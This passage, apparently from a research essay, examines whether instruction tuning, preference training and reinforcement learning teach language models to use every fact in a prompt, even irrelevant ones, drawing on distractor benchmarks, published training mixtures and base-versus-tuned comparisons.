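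In one experiment, researchers deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story. The best solver still got 77.7% right on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% with the questions. This suggests that the stories rarely included facts irrelevant to the question. For example, suppose Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. Without the question, a solver can't tell whether to compute 8 − 3 or 5 + 3. If the story leaves out Mary's 5 pens, 8 − 3 is the obvious guess. The lack of irrelevant facts is only part of the explanation, because the solvers also relied on particular words. A simplified network with no information about word order would multiply the numbers in a story if it contained the word "every".

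Patel and colleagues then made SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by altering 100 problems from ASDiv-A in nine ways. One of the alterations adds an irrelevant fact. In the original problem, Jack has 142 pencils and gives 31 to Dorothy, and the question is how many he has left. The altered version adds that Dorothy had 50 pencils, which doesn't change the answer of 111.

The best solver got only 43.8% of SVAMP right. Irrelevant facts are only part of the reason, since other alterations reorder the story, change its numbers or ask a different question. The researchers report that leaving out the 281 problems with an added irrelevant fact raised accuracy on the rest by 6.9 points. That implies the solver got about 26% of the 281 right, though some of them had also been altered in other ways. It got 78.3% right on SVAMP problems with only two numbers, which left little room for an irrelevant one.

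More than 281 of the problems probably contain an idle fact, because changing a question can make a fact idle. In one story, a school has 542 girls and 387 boys, and 290 more boys join. The original question is how many pupils the school now has, which needs all three figures. The altered question is how many boys it now has, which makes the number of girls idle.

The results suggest that the solvers' training problems seldom contained irrelevant numbers, which is early support for the first premise. But the older collections did contain some. One original ASDiv-A problem says that workers harvest 83 sacks of oranges a day, with 12 oranges in each sack, and asks how many sacks they will have after six days. The answer is 498, and the 12 isn't needed. The solvers were also tiny compared with current models and had learned from only a few thousand problems, so their scores are weak evidence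 of how a modern assistant would perform.

### What open developers mix together

Current training sets combine all these kinds of data, and *Olmo 3* gives one of the most detailed breakdowns. The supervised examples for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model divide as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,813 | 42% |
| Code | 669,352 | 30% |
| Instructions with requirements that a program can check | 356,252 | 16% |
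| Prompts in many languages | 97,156 | 4% |
| Safety | 86,224 | 4% |
| Open conversation | 82,856 | 4% |
| Tables and questions about the model itself | 5,263 | under 1% |

Maths, science and code make up almost three quarters of the examples, and much of that is likely to consist of self-contained problems. That share overstates their variety, because the developers reused many problems with different responses. The biggest maths source has about 753,000 examples but repeats problems sixteenfold, so it may contain only about 47,000 distinct ones. The instructions with checkable requirements are even closer to prompts in which every detail has a purpose, since somebody added each requirement to test whether the model obeyed it. The most likely place to find users who say more than they need to is open conversation, which is a small part of the total and comes mainly from WildChat, a collection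 of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

The developers removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning, wrong answers, excessive repetition, mentions of other companies' models, or too many Chinese characters. They also removed or cut back topics they considered irrelevant to the model, such as requests for images and large numbers of greetings, and dropped prompts that overlapped with their tests. None of these filters keeps or removes prompts based on whether they contain facts the task doesn't need. Some of this conversation data and the safety prompts came from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier open training recipe, so the two mixtures have much in common.

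Where a program checked the answers, filtering out wrong ones should have removed responses that an irrelevant fact made wrong, but not those that used one harmlessly.

For preference training, *Olmo 3* lists 200,000 prompts. About a fifth were real conversations from WildChat and a tenth were converted tasks from FLAN, a much larger combined share than in the supervised stage. No person compared the paired responses to these prompts. The preferred response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the reasoning that the larger model's response would nearly always be better. Such a pair discourages misuse of an irrelevant fact only if the small model misused it and the large one didn't. If both deducted the 28 minutes, the pair would differ in some other way.

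### Reinforcement learning, repositories and search

*Olmo 3* used roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million supervised examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts for one 7-billion-parameter version of the model. These counts are a poor guide to how much each stage influences the model, because the model attempts each reinforcement learning prompt many times.

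Developers also choose these prompts by difficulty, which may affect how many irrelevant facts remain. The method in *Olmo 3* subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each attempt's reward. If a model solves Julie's original problem in all eight attempts, the average is 1 and each attempt scores 1 − 1 = 0. The model learns nothing from the prompt, so the procedure discards it. If the problem mentions the pupils and two of the eight attempts deduct time for them, the average is 0.75, so the right answers score +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. The procedure keeps this prompt, and training discourages the deduction.

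*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes one of NVIDIA's open models, reports a similar filter. The developers dropped every competitive-coding prompt that an earlier version of the model had solved in all eight attempts, leaving only about 3,500 prompts. Filters like this should raise the share of problems whose irrelevant facts still mislead the model, but they can't add such problems to a collection that has none. People who write contest problems tend to cut whatever the solution doesn't need.

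*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists software engineering, search, tool use and long context among its reinforcement learning environments, alongside mathematics, coding and chat. In a software engineering task, the model typically receives a request to change a program along with the whole code repository, and most of the files have nothing to do with the change. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on these tasks as a separate stage, because the attempts are slow and need much longer contexts.

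*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds an environment in which the model answers questions from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model has to search the filings, extract the relevant evidence and cite its sources in its answer. A filing can be hundreds of pages long, and a question about one year's revenue might need only one line. The developers first had stronger models solve each question, then used how difficult the question proved to decide whether it went into supervised training or reinforcement learning.

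Irrelevant text is normal in these environments, and a model that tried to use all of it would fail. They are the strongest evidence against the first premise as a description of current training, and they appear to be growing in importance. As far as the descriptions show, though, they contain few short personal requests with one or two irrelevant facts. Most of the irrelevant text arrives when the model opens a file or runs a search, so the model can learn that search results are often useless without learning the same about what a user tells it.

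All of this evidence comes from open developers, since the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the training mixtures behind their current assistants. Meta released the weights of its Llama chat models but not the training data. Any of these companies may already train on prompts that contain stored notes about users, most of them irrelevant to the request, and outsiders could not tell. A company could run the deletion audit privately and publish only the resulting percentages.

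## How training on such prompts could teach a model to use everything

Suppose the first premise holds for the exam-style problems that make up much of the open training sets. Training on them can affect a model only through the number that training optimises, whether that is a penalty, a reward model's score or a reward for a right answer. For the second premise to be true, using everything in the prompt must improve at least one of these numbers, or at least not worsen it.

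### Two rules that earn the same reward

Every fact in Julie's original problem is relevant, so a model that follows the rule "use every fact" gives the same answer as one that follows the rule "use the relevant facts". If an automatic check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both models score 1 on every such problem, provided they make no other mistakes, and the reward does not favor either rule.

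Instruction tuning doesn't distinguish between the rules either, because two models that give the reference response the same probability get the same loss, even if they would treat an irrelevant fact differently.

Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that can produce many models that perform equally well on new data similar to the training data. In its examples, which range from medical imaging to language processing, such models behaved very differently once the data changed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains the reason formally. The usual training objective measures error only on data like the training data, so it doesn't determine what a model does with other kinds of data.

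The two rules produce different scores once some problems contain a fact that isn't needed. If 20 of the 1,000 problems did, and the model that uses every fact got those 20 wrong, it would score 980 and the other model 1,000. The difference is small, but it always favors the same rule, and training can build on it.

Reinforcement learning of this kind can weaken the habit of using every detail only if the model sometimes gets these problems right. The method in *Olmo 3* scores each attempt against the average for its prompt, so if all eight attempts wrongly deduct time for the pupils, the model learns nothing from the problem.

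### What the reward ignores

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained with reinforcement learning, rewarded right answers and a correct format without directly considering the reasoning. A correct attempt that discusses the 28 pupils for a page and then drops them would therefore get the same reward as one that never mentions them.

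*STaR* (2022), an early method that trained a model on its own successful attempts, produced reasoning of this kind. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is a tree. The answer is sensible and the remark about squirrels is true, but the remark doesn't support the answer. A procedure that keeps any reasoning that reaches the right answer would keep the remark too.

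Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This could happen if, for example, sound reasoning reaches the right answer in 95% of attempts and muddled reasoning in 60%. Sound reasoning would then earn more reward over many attempts, even though no single check evaluates the reasoning. Training would discourage the use of irrelevant facts in the same way, but only on problems that contain some.

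Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems, for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each answer needs. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has and includes an irrelevant sentence about walruses in an estuary. The reference solutions compute only what the question requires. Models trained on these solutions got essentially every problem right, up to the difficulty they had trained on. So supervised training can teach a model to ignore irrelevant facts if the prompts contain such facts and the responses leave them out.

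Those models did not quite learn to "use the relevant facts", though. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which introduced the problems, reports that models rarely computed anything unnecessary until the researchers replaced the question with one about another quantity in the same problem. The models then computed an average of about 0.5 unneeded quantities per solution. Puduppully and colleagues trace these extra computations to the original question. A problem built around one question presumably contains signs of that question, and the models relied partly on those signs. When the researchers added unneeded steps to the training solutions, the models wrote unneeded steps too.

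These models are tiny and have no knowledge of ordinary language, so they provide little evidence about how a large assistant starts out. They do show that the reference responses matter as much as the prompts.

### When a few idle facts get in

Real training sets contain some irrelevant facts, and a simple probability calculation gives a rough estimate of how many a model would need to see to learn that not all context matters.

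Suppose that 98% of the facts in a model's training prompts were relevant. The model is then given a new fact with a cue that it may be irrelevant, such as being about something the question doesn't mention. Suppose also that 50% of irrelevant facts have this cue, compared with 5% of relevant ones.

Out of 10,000 training facts, 9,800 are relevant, and 5% of those (490) have the cue. The other 200 are idle, and half of those (100) have it. So a fact with the cue has a probability of about 0.83 (490 out of 590) of being relevant, even though the cue is good evidence that the fact is idle.

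If half the training facts were relevant, 250 of the 5,000 relevant facts and 2,500 of the 5,000 irrelevant ones would have the cue. The probability that a fact with the cue is relevant would then be 250 / 2,750, or about 0.09.

If a share *r* of the facts is relevant, the odds that a fact matters are *r* / (1 − *r*) before the cue. The cue divides those odds by *k*, the number of times more likely it is to appear with an idle fact than with a relevant one. With *k* = 10 and 98% of facts relevant, the odds fall from 49 to 4.9, which is a probability of 4.9 / 5.9, or 0.83. With 50% relevant, they fall from 1 to 0.1, which is a probability of 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.09.

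| Share of training facts that were relevant | No cue | Cue 10 times likelier for an idle fact | Cue 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

On this account, using a fact that may not be relevant is a reasonable guess in training, where it would have been right five times out of six. The same guess is usually wrong on prompts where most facts are irrelevant, but the model still acts on the odds from training.

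The right-hand column shows that a strong enough cue outweighs even a 98% share. A model that has learned how speeches work, for example, has a very strong cue that the size of the class doesn't change the number of words. The calculation therefore predicts trouble with remarks that might matter, such as the five small kiwis in GSM-NoOp, and little trouble with plainly irrelevant ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found roughly this with recent models, though other explanations predict it too.

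The calculation also assumes a single share for all prompts, but a model could learn one share for maths exercises and another for search results. The numbers describe what the training data would justify. A trained network only approximates an ideal reasoner of this sort, so it may behave differently.

### What raters reward

The comparison formula in preference training, 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds equally to both cancels out. Suppose each score is a general quality *q* plus a bonus *w* for mentioning a particular fact from the prompt. If both responses mention it, the difference is (*q*_b + *w*) − (*q*_a + *w*) = *q*_b − *q*_a, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair about using that fact.

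If two responses are equal except that only one mentions the fact, the one that mentions it wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)), where *w* is the reward bonus for mentioning it. If that response wins a share *p* of such comparisons, the reward model learns *w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For example, if raters prefer the answer that mentions a fact 75% of the time when the fact is relevant and 20% of the time when it is irrelevant, a reward model that can tell the two cases apart learns a bonus of 1.10 for mentioning relevant facts and a deduction of 1.39 for mentioning irrelevant ones.

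A cruder reward model might detect only whether an answer refers to the prompt. If 98% of the comparisons involve relevant facts, answers that mention a fact win 0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 20% = 73.9% of the time, and the reward model gives every mention a bonus of 1.04, including irrelevant ones. Training the assistant on that score would encourage it to bring up the 28 pupils even though raters disliked such remarks.

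Whether raters do dislike them depends partly on taste, since a remark that recalls the user's job or family can look attentive.

Written instructions to judges leave this open as well. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) includes a prompt telling a model to compare two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, among other criteria, and to ignore length. A judge following it would mark down an unrequested paragraph about Julie's 28 pupils for relevance but might mark it up for depth and detail. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a prompt for explaining why a reward model preferred one response lists coverage as a real improvement and unnecessary length as a possible shortcut, and a judge could put the same paragraph under either heading.

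The closest evidence about people comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They saw up to four responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could hold the request constant when testing which features went with higher ratings. Responses that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Those that were one standard deviation closer to the prompt in meaning, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the texts, scored 3.69 points higher.

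The second figure is weak evidence of a reward for using what the user supplied. A response that answers the question resembles the prompt more than one that goes off topic or refuses, so ordinary relevance would score higher on this measure. The gain also shrank to 1.12 points in later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model.

The result on length may matter more. The effect of answer length on ratings grew by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of extra prompt length, so long answers did best on the longest prompts. A longer answer has more room for stray details, which a model can take from the prompt. Nobody measured whether the longer answers in this study included such details. The ratings also date from late 2023 and come from paid volunteers, who may differ from the raters that AI companies train.

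Adding information to an answer doesn't always raise a reward model's score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) examines how one reward model scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone scored highest. Adding that it is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score, which partly recovered once it was clear that the addition was true. This is a single example, and the extra fact came from the model's own knowledge. A rater might respond differently to a fact that the user had mentioned.

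Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether people and reward models prefer an answer that remarks on an irrelevant fact from the prompt to the same answer without the remark.

### Going back for the unused number

More direct evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models easy counting questions. Each question named two things, such as an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors, and asked how many things there were. The answer was always 2.

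In one case the user has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. Another friend thinks there are probably no more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it didn't reason first. With a large reasoning budget, it reached 2 early and noted that it might be overcomplicating the problem. Then it returned to the 13% and 61%, thinking their precision might be a hint. It reached 2 again, went back to the percentages, and answered 26, which is 13 times 2.

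The model's written explanation is the clearest published statement of the relevance assumption by a model. It wrote that the word "calculate" "suggests I need to use the given numbers mathematically rather than just count". The model had identified the right answer and the plain reading, but rejected both because they left some of the numbers unused.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the numerical version of the task fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. For DeepSeek R1, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. After reading the traces, Gema and colleagues concluded that the models try to use all the available information. They note that this may be desirable, since a careful solver should consider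 everything.

The same study includes a case where the extra facts were plausibly relevant. Claude Opus 4 had to predict a student's grade from a list of habits, including 6.2 hours of study, 6.4 hours of sleep and 9 hours of physical activity a day. The true grade was 7.3 out of 10. Without reasoning, the model predicted 7.2. With a short reasoning budget, it treated the physical activity as a concern and predicted 6.7, and with a long one it predicted 5. Longer reasoning gave each fact more chances to affect the result. Showing the models examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem.

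*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several kinds of task. Without distractors, longer reasoning helped on some tests and hurt on others, but with distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested. Errors may cause some of the extra length, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more while it tries to recover. Claude Opus 4's drop in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared when the experimenters set the reasoning budget.

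A trace is an unreliable record of how a model got its answer. Puduppully and colleagues found that on their hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. In the games example, the number 13 did end up in the answer, but the model could also have used it because it assumed that a question in the form of a puzzle must be difficult. Gema and colleagues found signs of this assumption in o3, which did worse on trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes and improved when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

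The problem didn't appear on ordinary school arithmetic either. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the hardest kinds of GSM-IC distractors, and accuracy hardly changed with the length of the reasoning. The models wrote under 1,000 tokens on those problems, and perhaps nothing prompted them to try using the irrelevant numbers.

### Why a model would learn the worse rule

If both rules fit the training data, the data alone don't explain why a model would learn to use everything. If the choice depended on accidents such as the random starting weights, as underspecification predicts, some models would use irrelevant facts and others would not. But all 25 models in the GSM-NoOp experiment did worse when irrelevant remarks were added, so something seems to push models toward using everything.

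Some researchers study such pushes by training models on data that fit several rules and then testing which rule they follow. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes this design, which linguists borrowed from an old argument about how children learn grammar from limited evidence. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small models on patterns that they could complete either by learning a general rule or by taking a shortcut, remembering which words filled which roles. Models with a larger vocabulary learned the rule, while those with a vocabulary of 100 words took the shortcut and failed when the researchers swapped the roles. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites theoretical work in which Kawata and colleagues similarly conclude that training data favour general mechanisms when varied and shortcuts when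 uniform.

Varied training data discourage a shortcut by making it harder to learn. Remembering the roles of 10,000 words, for example, is much harder than remembering the roles of 100. But "use every fact" is equally easy to apply however many names, numbers and stories the prompts contain, so more variety of that kind wouldn't discourage it. Only prompts that include facts the answer doesn't need would do that. The variety of a modern assistant's training data therefore doesn't by itself count against the second premise.

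*STaR* gives a small example of a model learning the worse of two rules. During training, the researchers showed the model some questions with the right answer marked as a hint, so that it would practise explaining that answer. The model could get the right result either by working out the answer or by copying the hint. It appeared to learn that the hinted answer was always correct, and began to justify it with little reasoning. The hint was far easier to use than the question, which is one general reason to expect a shortcut.

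The defender has a better reply, which is that the two rules are equal only for a solver who never overlooks anything. A real model sometimes misses a relevant fact, and an unused number is a good sign that it has. Teachers give this advice to pupils, and *RCOT* (2023) turned something like it into a prompting method: a model lists the conditions of a problem, works back from its solution to the problem that the solution would fit, and compares the two. (The prompt tells the model not to list conditions unrelated to the calculation, a precaution that textbook problems seldom require.)

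As an invented example, suppose a model overlooks a relevant fact in 10% of problems, and that checking for unused facts catches four in five of these mistakes, raising its accuracy from 90% to 98%. Suppose also that the check always leads to a wrong answer when a problem contains an irrelevant fact. If 20 of 1,000 training problems contain one, the model solves about 960 with the check and 900 without it. The check improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 8% of the problems contain an irrelevant fact. Rewarding right answers on such data would teach the model to go back for unused numbers, as Claude Opus 4 did with the 13%.

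The advantage disappears as models improve. A model that overlooks a fact in only 1% of problems gains less than a point from the check. The check would lower its score if more than about 0.8% of the problems contained an irrelevant fact, so at 2% the model would do better without it. But developers tend to discard problems that a model always solves and train on the ones it still gets wrong, so the check may still help on the problems that remain.

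## How models use context before and after instruction tuning

If training prompts teach assistants that everything in their context matters, an assistant should overuse irrelevant facts more than the base model it was made from. Researchers can check this only when the base model is available, as it is for many open models but not for the strongest closed ones.

Even with open models, the two versions are awkward to compare. A released assistant has usually gone through preference training as well as instruction tuning, so a difference doesn't show which stage caused it. The versions also need different input formats. During tuning, developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Using the template only for the tuned model changes the input as well as the model, while leaving it out for both tests the assistant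 in a form that almost nobody uses.

### Finding one sentence in irrelevant text

Wang and colleagues, who measured how much training responses depend on the user's text, also tested eight open models from five families before and after tuning. They hid one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They ran 400 versions of the test on each model, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence. The score was recall, the share of the expected keywords that appeared in the answer.

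With the chat template, six of the eight tuned models had lower recall than their base versions. The drops ranged from 0.4 to 15.3 points, the largest being from 100% to 84.7%. The other two tuned models had higher recall than their base versions, in one case 95.6% compared with 86.9%. Removing the template raised recall for all eight tuned models. The one that had scored 84.7% scored 99.3%, and none was more than three points behind its base version.

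The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but the template made them less likely to. Wang and colleagues examined attention in one middle layer as each model began its answer. In every model, adding the template moved attention away from the user's text and toward the text marked as the assistant's. They then forced two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models to give the user's text more weight. The larger model's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template. Its score on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic, fell slightly.

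They think this is because few of the training examples they measured depended on the user's text, so a model tuned on them would learn to give the user's turn less weight. To check this, they retrained models with a special marker on the prompts that depended on the user's text, and used the same marker in the tests. Llama 2 7B, tuned on ShareGPT, had a recall of 70% with the marker and 34% without it. They acknowledge that the marker may also have picked up other features of those prompts, such as their style.

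These results suggest that tuning reduced the models' use of context, but the test can't show whether the models assume that all context matters. Recall counts only the keywords, so an answer that gave the right sentence and then discussed three irrelevant ones would get full marks.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Irrelevant text is harder to ignore when it resembles the question, as passages from a retrieval system usually do. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA, using between one and ten Wikipedia passages that a search program fetched for each question. They were instructed to extract the answer from the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. An answer counted as correct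 if it included the reference answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven numbers of passages they tried. They tested no template for Falcon.

| Model | NQ: base | NQ: tuned | NQ: tuned, with template | TriviaQA: base | TriviaQA: tuned | TriviaQA: tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 57.6 | 20.1 | 33.6 |
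| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.8 | 18.8 | n/a | 44.7 | 37.2 | n/a |

The base models did better in every pair except Mistral on NQ, where the tuned model led by 2.5 points when it ran without its template. With a second instruction, which also asked for a piece of evidence from the passages, Mistral's base version led by 3.4 points instead.

Much of the gap between the base and tuned models comes from how the tuned models write answers rather than how they read the passages. On NQ, answers were limited to 15 tokens. Tuned models using their templates tended to write long answers despite the instructions, and an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses most of that limit. This probably explains much of Llama 2's 1.2%. Llama 3's tuned version wrote random text when it had only a few passages and no template, which accounts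 for most of its deficit on TriviaQA. The researchers also ran all the models with compressed, less precise weights.

The base models also had an advantage when the passages didn't contain the answer. They often gave it from memory, which counted as correct even though the prompt had asked for "NO-RES". The tuned models followed that instruction more often, though Llama 2's chat version still did so only 30% of the time when it had one passage. Removing the instruction helped the tuned models slightly, but the base models stayed ahead. Accuracy here reflects a mixture of reading, memory, instruction-following and brevity. If anything, the refusals are evidence against tuning as the source of the sufficiency assumption, since the tuned version of Llama 2 was better at recognising when the passages weren't enough.

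Comparing scores across different numbers of passages gives a rough check for distraction. Passages further down the search results are more likely to be irrelevant, so a model that tends to use every passage should gain less from them. Going from one passage to ten on NQ raised Llama 2's accuracy by 7.6 points for the base version and 5.0 for the tuned version without its template, as expected if tuning makes a model more easily distracted. But Falcon's gains were almost equal, at 5.2 and 5.3 points, and Mistral's tuned version gained 14.8 points while its base version gained 4.6. Extra passages also make it more likely that one contains the answer, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

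In one example printed by Cuconasu and colleagues, a distractor does seem to have caused a wrong answer. The question is who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. According to one passage, Burgess Meredith played him in the 1960s series, and a screenwriter wrote the character in a later film for Danny DeVito. Llama 2's base version answered Meredith, and the tuned version with its template answered DeVito. They didn't count how often this happened.

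Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to run several searches at once and copy out the useful parts of the results. With models of 7 billion parameters, the agent that began as a base model averaged 0.44 over seven question sets, and the one that began as an instruction-tuned model averaged 0.42. They suggest that instruction tuning may make a model less adaptable to new tasks. But with Search-R1, an older method in the same table, the tuned starting point did better, scoring about 0.40 against 0.35 for the base model. The advantage of starting from a base model seems to depend on the training method.

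### Following false statements

Researchers can measure context reliance more directly by putting a false statement in the context and seeing whether the model repeats it. Du, Wastl and colleagues did this with 3,462 false facts, each expressed in 19 ways (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, 2026). For instance, the statement that London is the capital of France could be a flat assertion, a rumour, a sarcastic remark or something said to a small child.

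After each statement, they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as following the context only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as following its memory only if it did the reverse. The context-following rate is the number of times the model followed the context divided by the number of times it followed either the context or its memory. For example, a model that followed the context 30 times, followed its memory 50 times and gave inconsistent answers 20 times would have a rate of 30 / 80 = 37.5%.

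In most pairs, the base version followed the false statements about as often as the tuned version or more often. The main exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed them at an average rate 18.1 points higher than its base version. The smallest Llama model was inconsistent. Its base version followed the context much more than its tuned version when the statements varied in how certain the speaker sounded, but much less when they varied in the source of the information.

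Du and colleagues tested each model only on facts it got right when the false statement was absent. This makes sense because a model can't answer from memory if it doesn't know the fact, but a base model and its tuned version may have been tested on different facts as a result. They dropped two of their 18 models for knowing fewer than 10% of the facts. They suggest that tuning makes models follow context less because it gives them an incentive to attend to instructions in the context, but that incentive seems more likely to make them follow context more.

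In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) controlled the input more tightly by giving the base and tuned versions of three small models identical text, with no chat template. They measured how often each version repeated a false claim rather than the truth. They presented each claim either in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage with supporting details, such as his supposed NBA career.

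| Model | One sentence: base (%) | One sentence: tuned (%) | Passage: base (%) | Passage: tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models far less likely to repeat a false claim stated on its own, but it made little difference when the claim came in a detailed passage. Tuning seems to have made the models less likely to accept unsupported contradictions, but not less likely to use context in general.

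The one-sentence prompts may exaggerate the change. Each prompt stated the false claim and then repeated it up to the missing word, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A base model has learned to continue text, and the most natural way to continue a repeated sentence is to copy its original ending. Some of the base models' high scores may therefore reflect copying rather than how much weight they give to information from a user.

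Pandere and colleagues also examined which attention heads determined whether a model used context or memory. In each pair, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most promoted use of the context reduced the base models' rate of following the one-sentence claims by 31 to 83 points, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. These results agree with the third premise, that tuning builds on what a model has learned from ordinary text, but here tuning had adjusted the existing mechanism toward memory.

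### Why context reliance rises and then falls

These comparisons test a model only before and after tuning. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) measured context reliance repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that it first rises and then falls. The study used three base models of about 7 billion parameters and three instruction datasets.

The conflicts between context and memory took several forms. Some contexts were altered biographies of real people, and others were passages about invented world events. In a third kind, the instruction conflicted with a famous quotation. For example, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the well-known "fonder".

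When Llama 2 7B was tuned on the TULU dataset, its accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% early on, then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the quotations rose from 40% to 70%, peaking well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, and then declined. Its average scores on ordinary tests of maths, knowledge and reading kept improving throughout, so the model wasn't getting worse overall.

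Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to examples whose answers the model already knows. One training example might say that Emmy loved playing the violin and ask what instrument she played. The model has never heard of Emmy, so it has to get the answer from the context. Another example might say the same about Einstein, but the model already knows that he played the violin.

During tuning, the upward push on the score of the right word is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. In a hypothetical example, the model might initially give "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein. The pushes are then proportional to 0.95 and 0.40, so Emmy's example has the larger effect, and the model can improve on it only by attending to the context.

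Once the model has learned to do that, the probabilities might be 0.95 for Emmy and 0.80 for Einstein, giving pushes of 0.05 and 0.20. Einstein's example now has four times the influence. The model can get its answer from either the context or stored knowledge, and stored knowledge points to it more strongly. Attending more to Einstein's name therefore reduces the remaining penalty fastest, but it leaves less attention for the context. As a result, when a later prompt says something false about a famous person, the model is more likely to answer from memory.

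They prove a version of this for a much simplified network with one layer, under conditions that include having at least as many examples like Emmy's as like Einstein's. Attention to the context increases at the first training step and decreases at the second. Real networks are more complicated, but experiments with Llama 2 7B support the explanation:

- Removing every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the Alpaca dataset, didn't prevent the fall on questions about false capitals. The model wasn't just memorising the facts that the test contradicted.
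- Keeping only the examples with a separate input text, about 30% of Alpaca, didn't prevent it either. Neither did tuning on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the context almost eliminated the fall, in both Alpaca and SQuAD.

This counts against the second premise, that training on purposive prompts teaches a model to use whatever its context contains. The sentence about Einstein is there for a purpose and contains the answer, but a model that already knows the answer can still learn from that example to use its context less. Julie's problem could have a similar effect. If every training problem about speeches used a realistic speaking rate, a model might learn to assume 150 words a minute and give less weight to the stated rate in a problem with a rate of 400.

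Adding examples with false contexts only partly offset the decline. When these examples equaled 10% of Alpaca's size, the tuned model followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on the quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, presumably because the added examples discouraged answers that happened to be true.

Tuning can also make models rely more on context. The fine-tuning experiments in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) kept the amount of text before each exam question fixed and varied how much of it came from the relevant subject. Training with relevant documents improved the models' performance, but made them less accurate without documents and more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. Of all the results on context reliance, this is the closest to the second premise, because the models practised with helpful context and came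 to depend on it.

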